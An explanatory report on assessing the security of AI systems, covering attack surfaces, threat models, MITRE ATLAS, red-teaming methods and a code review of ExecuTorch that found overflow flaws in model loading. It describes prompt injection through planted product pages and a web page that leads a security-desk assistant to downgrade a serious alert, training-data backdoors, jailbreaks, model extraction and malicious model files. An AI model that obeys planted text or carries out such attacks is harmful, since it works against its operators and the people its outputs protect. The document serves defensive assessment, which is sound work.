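# Security assessment of AI systems by combined teams: red teaming, penetration testing, reverse engineering, code review and adversarial machine learning

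## What there is to attack in an AI system

An AI system is a trained model together with the software, data, hardware, accounts and people through which an organization builds and uses it. A security assessment is a structured examination of how an adversary could make that system fail. Most of an AI system is ordinary software, so most of what engineers have learned from decades of assessing software still applies. The model is different because its behavior comes from training on data rather than from written rules that a reviewer could check line by line. An attacker can influence that behavior through the training data or the inputs the model receives.

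Five specialisms share the work of assessment. Secure code reviewers read source code for flaws an attacker could use. Penetration testers attack a running system, with permission and within an agreed scope. Reverse engineers examine a finished program, file or model to determine how it works without its source or documentation. Specialists in adversarial machine learning study attacks that exploit what a model has learned or is still learning. Data scientists use statistics to measure how often an attack succeeds and to check whether a dataset looks the way it should.

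Where to draw the boundary of an AI system is partly a choice. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) treats the model as one component among sensors, storage and other software. NVIDIA, in an introduction to its AI red team, also includes the processes that build the model and any system that uses its output to make a decision. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports from work at Microsoft that two applications built on the same model may be open to very different attacks. The wide boundary is therefore the useful one for security.

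### A support assistant and its parts

Suppose a retailer's customer-support assistant can search company documents and issue refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The serving software, which receives requests and runs the model, checks the customer's login and searches the document store for the returns policy. It then combines the company's standing instructions, the passages it found and the customer's message into one text and passes it to the model. The model, running on rented graphics processors, generates more text. If that text contains a refund request in the agreed format, the software calls a refund tool, which moves the money through its own account at the payment provider.

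Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes much the same arrangement for company chatbots in general: a language model, a library that connects it to other software, outside sources such as documents and databases, and applications that it can trigger. In the retailer's version, money moves when the model outputs text in a certain format, so anyone who can influence that text has some influence over the money.

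Security engineers usually classify an attacker's possible goals by which of three properties they would violate. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that data and behavior remain what the owner intended, and availability means that the system works when people need it. NIST (2025) classifies attacks on models in nearly the same way, but calls the first property "privacy" and counts both theft of the model and leakage of its training data as violations of it.

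| Part | In the support assistant | What an attacker could want | Specialisms that examine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers learned in training that determine the model's output | Confidentiality: a copy of an expensive model. Integrity: altered answers | Adversarial machine learning, reverse engineering |
| Training data | Old support conversations | Confidentiality: customers' details. Integrity: planted examples that teach a bad habit | Data science, adversarial machine learning |
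| Model files | The files that hold the weights on disk | Integrity: hidden code that runs when the file loads | Reverse engineering, secure code review |
| Serving software | The program that builds the text and runs the model | Integrity: running the attacker's own commands. Availability: a crash | Secure code review, penetration testing |
| Document store | Returns policies, manuals, internal notes | Confidentiality: the internal notes. Integrity: planted text that steers the model | Penetration testing, adversarial machine learning |
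| Tools | Refunds, order lookup | Confidentiality: other people's orders. Integrity: refunds that nobody is owed | Secure code review, penetration testing |
| Accounts | Staff logins, the refund tool's credentials | Confidentiality and integrity: acting as someone else | Penetration testing |
| Hardware | Rented graphics processors | Confidentiality: the model in transit or in memory. Availability: capacity tied up by costly requests | Reverse engineering, penetration testing |

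The last column gives only starting points, as the document store shows. Suppose a supplier can edit product pages that the assistant searches. A penetration tester will notice that an outsider can write to the store. Whether this matters depends on how the model responds to instructions planted in those pages, an attack known as prompt injection. A specialist in adversarial machine learning is the right person to test that.

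Smith and Ingram collect real cases for most of these parts. In early 2024 more than 100 malicious models were found on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Loading one of the files could run an attacker's code. In late 2022 attackers uploaded a package called "torchtriton" to the public index of Python software, using the name of a real component of the machine-learning library PyTorch. The standard installer gave priority to the public copy, which sent usernames, system settings and files from users' home directories to the attackers. A flaw in LangChain, a framework for connecting language models to other software, let attackers run arbitrary code through a component meant for arithmetic.

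In a laboratory attack on hardware called Hermes, researchers recovered entire neural networks by reading unencrypted traffic to a graphics processor. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so a retailer that rents its processors can reasonably give it low priority. Smith and Ingram judge that conventional intrusions against the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model, assuming the attacker already has access to the computers. A customer with only a chat window doesn't have that access, so the practical way for them to attack is through the text box.

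A team can't examine components it doesn't know about, so Harguess and Ward (2025), in *Offensive Security for AI Systems*, start an assessment with an inventory. They call it an AI bill of materials, and it lists data sources, datasets, models with their versions and settings, processing pipelines, deployment environments and client applications. Compiling the inventory can itself reveal problems, such as an outdated library or training data from an unchecked source.

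### Vulnerabilities, threat models and access

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use to cause harm. NIST's glossary entry *vulnerability* lists more than a dozen definitions, one of which covers any flaw or exposure that could lead to a failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability. An exploit is the method or code used to take advantage of the weakness. For example, if the refund tool never checks that an order belongs to the customer who is asking, the missing check is a vulnerability, and a message that gets the model to call the tool with a stranger's order number is an exploit. The engineering association IEEE adds that a vulnerability causes harm only if there is an attacker able to use it and a way to reach it.

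A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have. The assistant could be attacked by a dishonest customer with a chat window and an evening to spend, or by a contractor with a login to the training servers. These two threat models require almost entirely different tests.

Bullwinkel and colleagues break each attack into five elements: the system, the actor, the tactics and techniques, the weakness, and the impact. In the example of the stranger's refund, these would be the support assistant, a dishonest customer, a misleading message, the missing ownership check, and lost money. They recommend choosing the impact first and working backwards to the attacks that could cause it, because a team that starts from a favorite attack may well demonstrate a problem that doesn't matter. Their actor can also be an honest user who causes a failure by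 accident, which is broader than the term's usual meaning in security.

Access also determines what a test can reveal. White-box testers have the code and weights, while black-box testers have only inputs and outputs. NIST defines the terms by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data and architecture, and a black-box attacker knows little or nothing. A gray-box attacker knows something in between, such as the architecture but not the weights. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and justifies white-box analysis as a test against the worst case.

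Testers can have different access to different parts of the same system. If the retailer rents its model from another company, its testers can read every line of the refund tool but can only send queries to the model. NIST classifies what attackers control separately from what they know. Attackers may control the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs to the finished model, or they may only be able to query it. The supplier with the product page may know nothing about the model and still be able to put text into its input.

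### The stages of development

An attacker can get into the system long before customers start using it. NVIDIA's framework divides development into eight stages: ideation (deciding what to build), data collection, data processing, training, evaluation, deployment in a working system, monitoring, and end-of-life, when the system is retired. For the retailer, ideation includes deciding whether to let the assistant issue refunds, a decision that probably matters more for security than most of the code written afterwards. End-of-life includes closing the refund tool's account at the payment provider.

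Each stage depends on the one before and the tools are closely connected, so NVIDIA expects that a compromise at one point will likely affect others. MLflow, which tracks experiments, and TensorBoard, which displays the progress of training, have no authentication by default. Developers often start Jupyter, a popular environment for running code in a browser, with authentication turned off. This does little harm on an isolated laptop, but if other people can reach the machine, they may gain access to the training environment. NVIDIA therefore recommends network restrictions and separate privileges for separate stages.

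The stage also limits which attacks on the model are possible. In NIST's classification, attackers poison a model during training by corrupting its data or parameters. Once the model is in use, they can feed it deceptive inputs or query it for secrets. A backdoor requires the attacker to act at both stages. For example, an attacker could add conversations to the retailer's training data in which an odd phrase always gets an instant refund, but would later have to type that phrase as a customer.

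Engineers often quantize a model before deployment, storing its weights at lower numerical precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Smith and Ingram cite research in which quantization itself triggers malicious behavior. A team that evaluates only the full-precision version could miss this behavior in the deployed model.

### ATT&CK and ATLAS

Assessors can draw on two public catalogs of what attackers do, both maintained by MITRE, an American organization that runs research centers for the federal government. The older one, ATT&CK, covers attacks on conventional computer systems, and MITRE (2026) describes it as grounded in real-world observations. It is organized by tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting an initial foothold. Each tactic includes techniques for achieving it, such as a phishing email. Version 20, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to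 October 13, lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems.

ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, applies the same layout to attacks on AI. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a security training company, the May 2026 release had 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies. Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK, since an intruder moving through a network toward a model behaves much like any other. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers the ways of reaching a model, from public queries to possession of the weights. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as building a copy of the target to practice on.

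One case study in the guide shows both. In 2020, Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that approved requests for cloud computing resources. The team queried the model until it could build a working copy, found inputs that the copy mishandled, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused.

That case was an exercise Microsoft ran against itself. ATLAS draws on realistic demonstrations by red teams as well as on observed attacks (MITRE, 2023), although CyberDefenders describes its case studies as real attacks on real systems. An entry may therefore describe a technique that criminals use, or one that competent people have only shown to work. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has since added a filter for the maturity of each technique. It also reports monthly releases and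 more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a project begun in 2024. With the catalog growing this fast, the lack of an entry is poor evidence that an attack is impossible.

The ATLAS and ATT&CK catalogs serve mainly as a checklist and a shared vocabulary in an assessment. Bullwinkel and colleagues map their techniques to both whenever they can. MITRE's staff also use ATLAS to study incidents. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how they mapped attacks involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that acts without continuous human oversight, to find the techniques attackers most depend on. The two catalogs are less clearly divided than they were, because version 20 of ATT&CK includes techniques focused on AI.

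### How the field began

Researchers were attacking learned models well before anyone called it red teaming. NIST traces attacks on spam filters to 2004 and the first poisoning attacks, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006. In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and colleagues published the results of an Oxford workshop in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which called for bringing working methods from computer security into AI. They were mostly concerned with people using AI to do harm, but they also urged developers to make extensive use of red teaming, in which experts attack their own organization's systems and practices within limits that prevent lasting damage.

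Microsoft officially established its AI Red Team the same year. According to Microsoft, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed it from cybersecurity experts, and researchers who studied harmful behavior in AI began working with it later. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the early team looked mainly for traditional security flaws and evasion attacks, which alter inputs so that a model misclassifies them.

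Few other organizations were ready to do the same. In Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), 25 of 28 organizations surveyed said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and security analysts tended to regard the danger as futuristic. The sample is small, and Microsoft used the same post to announce a remedy, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Microsoft built the matrix with MITRE and other organizations and laid it out like ATT&CK so that analysts would not have to learn a new scheme. It already recorded that attackers combine phishing and movement through a network with attacks on the model. MITRE relaunched the matrix as ATLAS in 2021.

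Also in 2020, Tjoa, Buttinger and colleagues, from an Austrian university and the Austrian armed forces, proposed a single testing process that combined three existing disciplines. Risk management would establish what an attacker stood to gain and what controls were already in place. Adversarial machine learning would test the robustness of the trained model, and penetration testing would examine the system around it, including tampering with sensor data. They called the workflow a first draft and warned that penetration testing can never guarantee security, because even if testers find every bug an attacker could have found, the next update can introduce another.

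## Penetration test, red-team exercise, audit and benchmark: what each can show

When a company says its AI product passed a security assessment, it may have done any of four different things. A penetration test is an authorized attack, within an agreed scope, that shows which weaknesses an attacker could exploit and with what effect. A red-team exercise is an authorized attempt to reach a chosen goal by whatever route a particular adversary would take. An audit compares a system, its records and its owner's procedures with a list of requirements. A benchmark gives a model a fixed set of inputs and scores the outputs by a fixed rule.

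If the retailer hires penetration testers to attack its refund tool for two weeks and they find nothing, it has learned that these testers couldn't break the tool in that time with the access they had. NIST's glossary entry *penetration testing* lists seven definitions, which differ on access. In one, the testers work from all available documentation, including source code, while another only requires them to imitate real attackers. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), which NIST published for US federal agencies, adds that real attackers can take as long as they need and use disruptive techniques that testers tend to avoid. It also describes an assessment as a snapshot of security at one moment.

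The retailer could instead ask a red team to move $10,000 in refunds to an account the team controls. The team might use the chat window, or phone the help desk and talk a clerk into resetting a password. NIST's glossary defines a *red team exercise* as one that targets an organization's missions or business processes under real-world conditions. Penetration testing, by contrast, may take place mostly in a laboratory, according to the US government's catalog of security controls, as reproduced by ATO Pathways.

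Red teams often work covertly, with permission from senior management but without the knowledge of the technical staff, so the exercise also tests whether anyone notices the attack. But Scarfone and colleagues write that covert testers normally exploit the most rudimentary weaknesses they find and leave many others unidentified. If the red team fails to get its $10,000, the retailer learns that its defenses held against one adversary with one goal, but it still knows little about the routes nobody tried.

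Auditors work mostly from documents. The closest equivalent in Scarfone and colleagues' guide is examination, in which reviewers check policies, architecture diagrams, settings and logs against the organization's requirements. They consider examination more likely than testing to reveal weaknesses in policy and configuration. LIMSWiki's *Penetration test*, however, describes penetration tests as one component of a full security audit, and cites the payment card industry's standard, which requires them regularly and after system changes. A clean audit establishes that the system met the listed requirements, at least as far as the records show. If no requirement covers instructions hidden in product pages, the support assistant can pass its audit and still follow them.

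Benchmarks are the easiest of the four to repeat. The retailer could run the same 500 known attack prompts through two models and buy the one that resists more of them. But a perfect score covers only those 500 prompts, and an attacker can write another after seeing how the model responds. Security benchmarks can also use normal inputs. *AI security testing*, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, recommends checking a model against a test set of normal inputs and expected outputs to detect whether someone has permanently altered it by poisoning. This probably wouldn't reveal a backdoor that responds only to an odd phrase, because the phrase wouldn't be in the test set.

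None of the four methods can guarantee security. Tjoa and colleagues gave this warning about penetration testing, and CSET (2025), a policy research center at Georgetown University, gave it about red teaming. OWASP's practical answer is to make testers list what they didn't test and count each gap as a finding. A report stating "we did not test the route by which suppliers upload product pages" is much more useful to the retailer than one that omits suppliers.

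### Two procedures, phase by phase

NIST SP 800-115 (Scarfone and colleagues) divides a conventional penetration test into four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on October 20, has eight phases for systems built on generative AI. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the work in each phase when the draft went out for public comment in July. The OWASP column below follows that description.

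| Work to be done | NIST SP 800-115 | OWASP manual |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the terms | Planning: set goals and rules, and document management's approval | Planning: set objectives and rules of engagement, and assemble the right skills |
| Learn about the target | Discovery, first part: collect names and addresses, and scan for open services | Reconnaissance: study the system's design, behavior and defenses |
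| Find likely weak points | Discovery, second part: compare those services with databases of known vulnerabilities | Attack surface mapping: chart data flows, trust boundaries and guardrails, and match them to catalogs of threats |
| Attack | Attack: exploit a suspected vulnerability to confirm it | Exploitation: try prompt injection, poisoned data, model extraction and attacks hidden in images or audio |
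| Extend the attack | Attack, continued: gain higher privileges, install tools and return to discovery | Persistence: test whether a compromise outlasts one chat session, and push the system into restricted actions |
| Judge the damage | Attack, continued: analyze what an intruder could read, change or remove | Impact assessment: establish what data leaked and how far the damage spreads, and rate its severity |
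| Report | Reporting: keep logs throughout, then give risk ratings and advice on repairs | Reporting: give reproducible scores, written for executives, engineers and compliance staff |
| Repair | Covered separately, after the four phases | Remediation: turn each confirmed attack into a detection rule and a repeatable test |

The two procedures begin in much the same way and diverge once the testers start studying the target. A conventional tester can identify the version of a web server and look up its known flaws. A tester of a language model can infer which family it belongs to from the way it refuses unsafe requests. Testers can then take attack prompts from public repositories, but under OWASP's testing guidance they tailor the prompts to the system. The retailer, for example, would learn very little about its refunds from a prompt that got a general chatbot to insult someone.

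Persistence in a conventional test might mean leaving a program on a server. It can also take a different form in an AI agent with long-term memory, where a tester could leave a sentence claiming that a certain customer's refunds need no checking, and a virus scanner would not flag that sentence.

An exploit that works once is usually enough to confirm a conventional vulnerability, but a prompt may work on the third attempt and fail on the next ten. The draft manual therefore called for measures that take repeated trials to estimate, such as attack success rate and pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. This variability also makes the remediation phase more valuable. If the testers give the retailer their successful attacks as automated tests, it can rerun them whenever its model supplier releases a new version.

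Scarfone and colleagues' loop from attack back to discovery is worth keeping for AI systems. A tester who persuades the assistant to list its tools has new targets that a plan written before that conversation would not have included.

### How "AI red teaming" came to mean prompting

OWASP's manual covers safety and robustness as well as security, a much wider scope than the 2008 guide's. This reflects a change in how the term "red teaming" is used. The term spread in the United States through Cold War military simulations, in which a red team played the enemy and a blue team played the home side. Computer security specialists adopted it for people who break into networks or buildings as a real attacker would, and AI developers then took it from computer security.

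AI red teaming came to be associated with prompting language models, as CSET described in an article about the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference. The White House co-hosted a contest there in which thousands of people signed up to test eight language models by typing prompts. Their challenges included getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a math problem and getting it to reveal a fake credit card number. Publicity about the expert "red teams" that had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 strengthened the association. This version of red teaming probably caught on because anyone can try a prompt without access to a model's inner workings, and the results make good demonstrations.

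CSET noted that the narrow meaning of red teaming excludes models that don't take language as input, and that it concentrates on harmful outputs and neglects defense against intruders. Someone who steals a model can run it without any of the developer's restrictions, and prompting the model doesn't test how well the developer guards its files. Some large companies used the term more broadly. Google's published list of red-team attacks included copying a model and planting backdoors in it, and NVIDIA's covered the whole development process.

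At the end of 2024, "AI red teaming" still had no settled meaning. Participants from universities, government and industry at a CSET workshop that December agreed that it had no established best practices. CSET's 2025 summary adds that people often use "red teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", which means finding out what a model can do, and that most exercises test a model in isolation from the system around it. Sankar and Dunn's proposal for OWASP's work in this area, *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation Guidelines Initiative*, described AI red teaming as predominantly a way of reducing risk and "not pen testing".

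Published guidance has since moved back toward whole systems. The red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) has one step for individual prompts and a separate one for the entire system. OWASP (2025) announced a guide covering issues that range from weaknesses in the model to problems in how it connects to other software. Whether AI and security red teams should merge remains in dispute, but a buyer who hears that a product has been "red-teamed" can still ask whether the team attacked anything besides the text box.

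### Penetration without a break-in

Prompting a model that has some authority can do serious damage without producing the usual signs of a successful penetration test, such as a stolen password or control of a server. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes a definition for this situation and illustrates it with an assistant at a company's security desk that reads alerts, summarizes logs, looks up reports on current threats and recommends a severity rating for each incident.

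An outsider attacking the company has no login to the security desk's systems but controls some text that the assistant will read, such as a filename or the web page behind a suspicious link. The outsider puts up a page that looks like a software update notice and includes an instruction for automated systems to treat related alerts as false positives. The assistant retrieves the page, follows the instruction and downgrades a serious alert, so the incident never reaches a human analyst. The outsider hasn't stolen a password or run code on the security desk's machines.

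Allahbakhsh and colleagues define a penetration of an AI system as a case where an adversary can feasibly induce AI-governed behavior that violates an operational objective under a stated threat model. A tester has to show that an attack meets all four conditions in this definition.

The threat model defines what the tester may assume. Here the attacker has no credentials and can't see the assistant's instructions or change its weights, but can place text where the assistant will read it. Conventional threat models often focus on factors such as network position and login status. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want threat models to record with equal care who can influence what the model reads, whether by editing a web page, commenting on a support ticket or leaving feedback.

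An attack is feasible if the adversary in that threat model could carry it out. A test that involves editing the model's weights shows what an outsider could do only if the outsider could first get into the place where the company stores its models. The planted page easily meets this condition, because security software takes in web addresses, filenames and email headers that attackers have chosen.

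AI-governed behavior is anything the system does that a learned model materially shapes, including summaries, rankings and calls to tools. The tester has to follow the model's output through the rest of the system. If the assistant writes "false positive" but a fixed rule sends the alert to an analyst anyway, the attacker has fooled the model without stopping the escalation. An analyst's approval is weaker protection when the assistant also chooses what the analyst sees. If a misleading summary leads the analyst to close the case, the model has still materially shaped the outcome.

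Finally, the behavior has to violate an operational objective, an outcome the system should preserve even under attack. The objective must be specific enough to test, such as "the assistant never downgrades or closes a serious incident without an analyst's confirmation" rather than "the assistant should be trustworthy."

Allahbakhsh and colleagues would test this example by first giving the assistant the alert without the planted page and confirming that it recommends escalation. They would then repeat the run many times with the page in place, recording the model version, the retrieved text and every tool call. The baseline is needed because an assistant with poor judgment might downgrade the alert even without the page. This is a worked example, not an experiment, so it has no measured success rate.

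The proposal by Allahbakhsh and colleagues is a smaller break with existing practice than the word "rethinking" suggests. One of NIST's definitions describes penetration testers as trying to circumvent or defeat a system's security features, and an assistant that sorts security alerts is arguably one of those features. NIST's definition of a red-team exercise already treats missions and business processes as the target. The proposal in effect applies the red team's idea of success to penetration testing, with stricter requirements for evidence. That is useful because many organizations will buy a penetration test but never commission a red team.

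### Harder cases

Suppose the retailer's assistant tells an honest customer that the returns period is 60 days when it is 30. The error could be expensive if thousands of customers hear it, but it isn't a penetration because nobody induced it. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would classify it as a non-security model failure and might leave it to the people responsible for model quality. That seems right as long as those people pass it on. If a dishonest customer could reliably trigger the error and use it to collect refunds, it would give an attacker a feasible path.

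A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its restrictions, is harder to classify when it yields only public facts. Suppose a customer tricks the retailer's assistant into explaining how to pick a common lock, which is information found in any library. There is an adversary and a feasible path, and the model did something it would normally refuse to do. But if the retailer's stated objectives concern refunds and customer records, the attack violates none of them. Allahbakhsh and colleagues classify this as "behavioral susceptibility", which may warrant monitoring or further tests. If the retailer had listed "never explain how to defeat a lock" as an objective, the same conversation would be a confirmed penetration.

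Under OWASP's testing guidance, testers instead consider how hard it would be for users to get the content elsewhere, and a test fails only if the likely harm is more than the organization can accept. By that standard, the lock-picking answer would probably pass under either list of objectives. OWASP's approach is better for deciding what to repair first, but it can hide a weakness, since a prompt that gets public facts out of the assistant may later get a customer's address out of it.

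The definition by Allahbakhsh and colleagues does not cover an intruder who copies a model's weights from a server. It requires the attacker to induce AI-governed behavior, and copying a file induces none, since the assistant goes on answering customers as before. Any conventional tester would still call this a successful penetration. Allahbakhsh and colleagues intend their definition to include conventional penetration as a special case, and they write that it fully covers theft of sensitive data. An attacker who reconstructs the model by sending it thousands of queries might qualify, because the model's answers are behavior. The easiest fix is to keep the older criterion alongside the new one, so that a tester succeeds by compromising either a protected resource or an operational objective.

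### Who decides what counts as failure

The lock-picking case points to the main objection to this definition. An organization can write its objectives as it likes, so a broad enough objective could turn any failure into a penetration. If the retailer's objective is that the assistant should always be helpful and accurate, then anyone who gets it to give a silly answer has penetrated the system. Allahbakhsh and colleagues themselves describe objectives as dependent on context and "partly normative", meaning that they depend partly on judgments about what the system ought to do.

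They reply that testers must fix both the objectives and the criteria for failure before testing begins, so that a tester who gets an odd answer can't then look for an objective it violates. For the security desk, failures include rating a serious incident below the threshold for escalation, leaving signs of a break-in out of the summary and recommending closure despite evidence of compromise. Clumsy wording doesn't count as a failure, and neither does a rating that an analyst would merely have put differently.

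This keeps the objectives from being stretched afterwards, but they can still be badly chosen at the start. A retailer that defines failure as an undeserved refund of more than $500 could receive a clean report on an assistant that gives an undeserved $499 to anyone who asks twice. Two companies with the same assistant could also get opposite results because one wrote stricter objectives. The problem is milder in conventional testing, where clients also choose the scope, because an intruder in the customer database is a serious finding under almost any scope. Readers therefore need to see the objectives and failure criteria alongside the result. Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that no reporting standard for such tests exists yet, and that without one, a single harmful output may be rated critical in one report while repeated manipulation is dismissed in another as a matter of model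 quality.

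## Secure code review: flaws in the software that loads and runs models

To load a model, a program opens the model's file, works out the size of each block of numbers, reserves memory and copies the numbers in. Whoever made the file, possibly a stranger, chose those sizes. Reviewers who read the program's source code can find mistakes that a tester who sees only the running program might never trigger.

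Suppose the retailer downloads a free model to run a small version of its assistant on its shop staff's tablets. A reviewer would begin with a threat model in which the attacker has no login to the tablets but can put anything in the model file, so every value read from the file is untrusted. The reviewer then follows those values through the code to the places where a bad one could do harm, such as a memory allocation or a system command, and looks for a check along the way.

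Reviewing a large program by hand takes longer than most clients will pay for, so reviewers also use tools. Static analysis tools search code without running it, usually for patterns that have caused problems in other programs. Fuzzers run the program on many malformed inputs and watch for crashes.

### The ExecuTorch assessment

The retailer's tablets might well use ExecuTorch, which runs models built with the machine-learning library PyTorch. It is designed for devices ranging from laptops to phones and embedded systems, and it loads models from files in its own PTE format. In early 2026, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) had the security company Trail of Bits review ExecuTorch.

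*PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment* (Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren, 2026) reports 42 findings: eight of high severity, 14 medium, 19 low and one undetermined. The three consultants spent nine engineer-weeks on the work between January 12 and February 11, with full access to the source code and documentation. They first asked whether a malicious PTE file could corrupt the memory of the program that loads it, and they found many ways it could. Thirty-two of the findings concern missing or inadequate checks on data.

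The threat model also affected the ratings. Several of ExecuTorch's loaders, the components that fetch model data, contain the same faulty check. The reviewers rated it high in severity in three loaders that read from files. In the loader that reads from memory, they rated it low in severity and difficult to exploit, because developers of embedded devices typically build that data into the firmware, where an attacker can't easily replace it.

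### An addition that wraps around

That faulty check is an example of the most common flaw in ExecuTorch, unchecked integer arithmetic. A PTE file contains segments and records the offset (starting position) and size of each one. Before reading a segment, the program should confirm that the segment lies inside the file. ExecuTorch did this in several places by checking that `offset + size <= limit`.

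This is correct in ordinary arithmetic, but a computer stores an integer in a fixed number of bits. The largest 32-bit unsigned integer is 4,294,967,295, and adding one to it gives zero, like a car's odometer rolling over.

Suppose the limit is 1,000 bytes and an attacker's file gives an offset of 4,294,967,280 and a size of 32. The true sum is 4,294,967,312, but the counter returns to zero at 4,294,967,296, so the computer gets 16. Since 16 is less than 1,000, the check passes. The program then adds the offset to the memory address where the data begins. On a 32-bit device, that addition also wraps around, and the program starts reading 16 bytes before the data.

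The fix is to check `offset <= limit` first and then `size <= limit - offset`. The attacker's offset fails the first comparison. The subtraction can't wrap, because the program only reaches it when the offset is no larger than the limit.

An attacker can deliberately overflow the 64-bit integers used by most phones and laptops, even though these go up to about 18 quintillion and are unlikely to overflow by accident. Cygan and colleagues built a PTE file containing a tensor, a block of numbers with a stated shape, measuring 2,097,152 by 2,097,152 by 1,048,576. Its 2^62 numbers take four bytes each, so they need 2^64 bytes, which wraps to zero in a 64-bit integer. ExecuTorch therefore accepted a buffer of only 64 bytes for the tensor and began writing 2^62 numbers into it.

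The program crashed. Cygan and colleagues judge that an attacker who chose the numbers more carefully could overwrite neighboring data that controls what the program does next, and so potentially run their own code.

Another high-severity finding was a reversed comparison in ExecuTorch. When the program checked the size of a stored block of data against the number of bytes requested, it rejected blocks larger than the request and accepted smaller ones. With one malformed file, the program tried to write more than 16 million bytes starting just past the end of a 1,896-byte region. This kind of mistake is easy to miss when skimming because the check is in the right place and has a sensible error message.

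### What each method found

The reviewers used several tools alongside manual reading, and the results were very uneven.

| Method | How it works | Result on ExecuTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Clang | A compiler, here set to give extra warnings | Hundreds of warnings about risky number conversions, reported as one finding |
| Cppcheck | Static analysis for common errors in C and C++ | Possible memory errors in other projects' code, but no security flaw in ExecuTorch itself |
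| CodeQL | Static analysis that can follow values through a program | One finding, which fuzzing also identified |
| Semgrep, existing rules | Static analysis that matches code against patterns | Nothing new; it flagged one flaw the reviewers had already reported |
| Semgrep, five custom rules | The same tool, with patterns written during the review | 26 further variants of known flaws |
| libFuzzer | A fuzzer that favors inputs reaching new parts of the code | 23 findings |

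The contrast between the two Semgrep rows is probably the most useful result for anyone buying a code review. The existing rules included Trail of Bits' private ones, and a client who had run them alone would have seen a nearly clean result. The custom rules worked because the reviewers had already found examples of the flaws and could describe how they appeared in this code. One rule searched for unsafe additions inside ExecuTorch's own checking macro, which general rules would not be written to cover, and found 12 more. Another searched for endless loops like one the reviewers had found, but found no others. The 26 variants are places in the code rather than additional numbered findings, and some overlap with findings reported separately.

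Fuzzing produced the most findings, 23, but only two are of high severity. Cygan and colleagues don't credit a tool for five of the eight high-severity findings, which suggests that manual review found them. A fuzzer could easily miss these because random changes to a file are very unlikely to produce three dimensions whose product needs exactly 2^64 bytes. The main fuzzing program also loaded its test files through the in-memory loader, so it never ran the file loaders, where the faulty addition was most serious.

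Even so, fuzzing took little effort for what it found. The reviewers had a language model draft the fuzzing program, then adjusted it as they went. They ran it with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it touches memory it shouldn't. Without it, a small out-of-bounds read may cause no visible failure. The reviewers reproduced each crash on a clean copy of ExecuTorch to find its cause.

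Custom rules can also miss flaws. The CodeQL query that Cygan and colleagues published for overflows in bounds checks excludes 64-bit arithmetic because, according to a comment in the code, overflow is much less likely there. This is a reasonable way to reduce false alarms about accidental overflows, but an attacker can choose numbers that cause one. On a 64-bit system, the query would miss the additions that the reviewers rated most serious.

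### What the review left out, and what the developers repaired

Nine engineer-weeks was not enough to cover all of ExecuTorch. The reviewers concentrated on the C++ code that loads and runs models and gave less attention to the Python code that exports them. ExecuTorch's backends pass work to particular kinds of hardware or specialized libraries. The reviewers examined four of these but did not look in depth at those for Apple's CoreML, Qualcomm, MediaTek, Samsung and others. They also left out the code that connects ExecuTorch to Android and iOS. If the retailer's tablets run Android, the review did not cover all the code that runs between loading the model and displaying its output.

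Cygan and colleagues are convinced that more high-severity flaws remain in ExecuTorch, given how many they found in a limited time. That inference seems fair. They advise developers not to load models from untrusted sources until ExecuTorch's validation has improved significantly.

From April 27 to 29, Trail of Bits checked the fixes. ExecuTorch's developers had resolved 37 of the 42 findings, partly resolved three and left two unresolved. The 37 included seven of the eight high-severity findings. The eighth involves an old feature that lets a model file corrupt memory. The developers had turned the feature off in the open-source version but were still using it internally.

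Both unresolved findings are of low severity. One is an endless loop, which remains open because its cause lies in XNNPACK, a library that other people maintain. The other lets a file trigger an enormous memory allocation by declaring too many dimensions, and it remains open because the developers hadn't agreed on a limit.

Besides making individual repairs, the developers extended fuzzing to more of the code and built a validation layer to reject bad PTE files early. This should help with flaws that nobody has reported yet, although the three-day check looked only at specific fixes and did not review the whole program again.

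Cygan and colleagues suggest writing the next generation of ExecuTorch in a memory-safe language such as Rust, where an attempt to write outside a buffer stops the program before it corrupts anything. The attacker then causes a crash instead of gaining control. This would address most of the findings, but not the most direct way they found to run code, because that was in Python, which is already memory-safe.

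### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file. *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) cites an estimate that 80% of openly shared models used it in 2023. Monthly downloads of pickle models from Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025.

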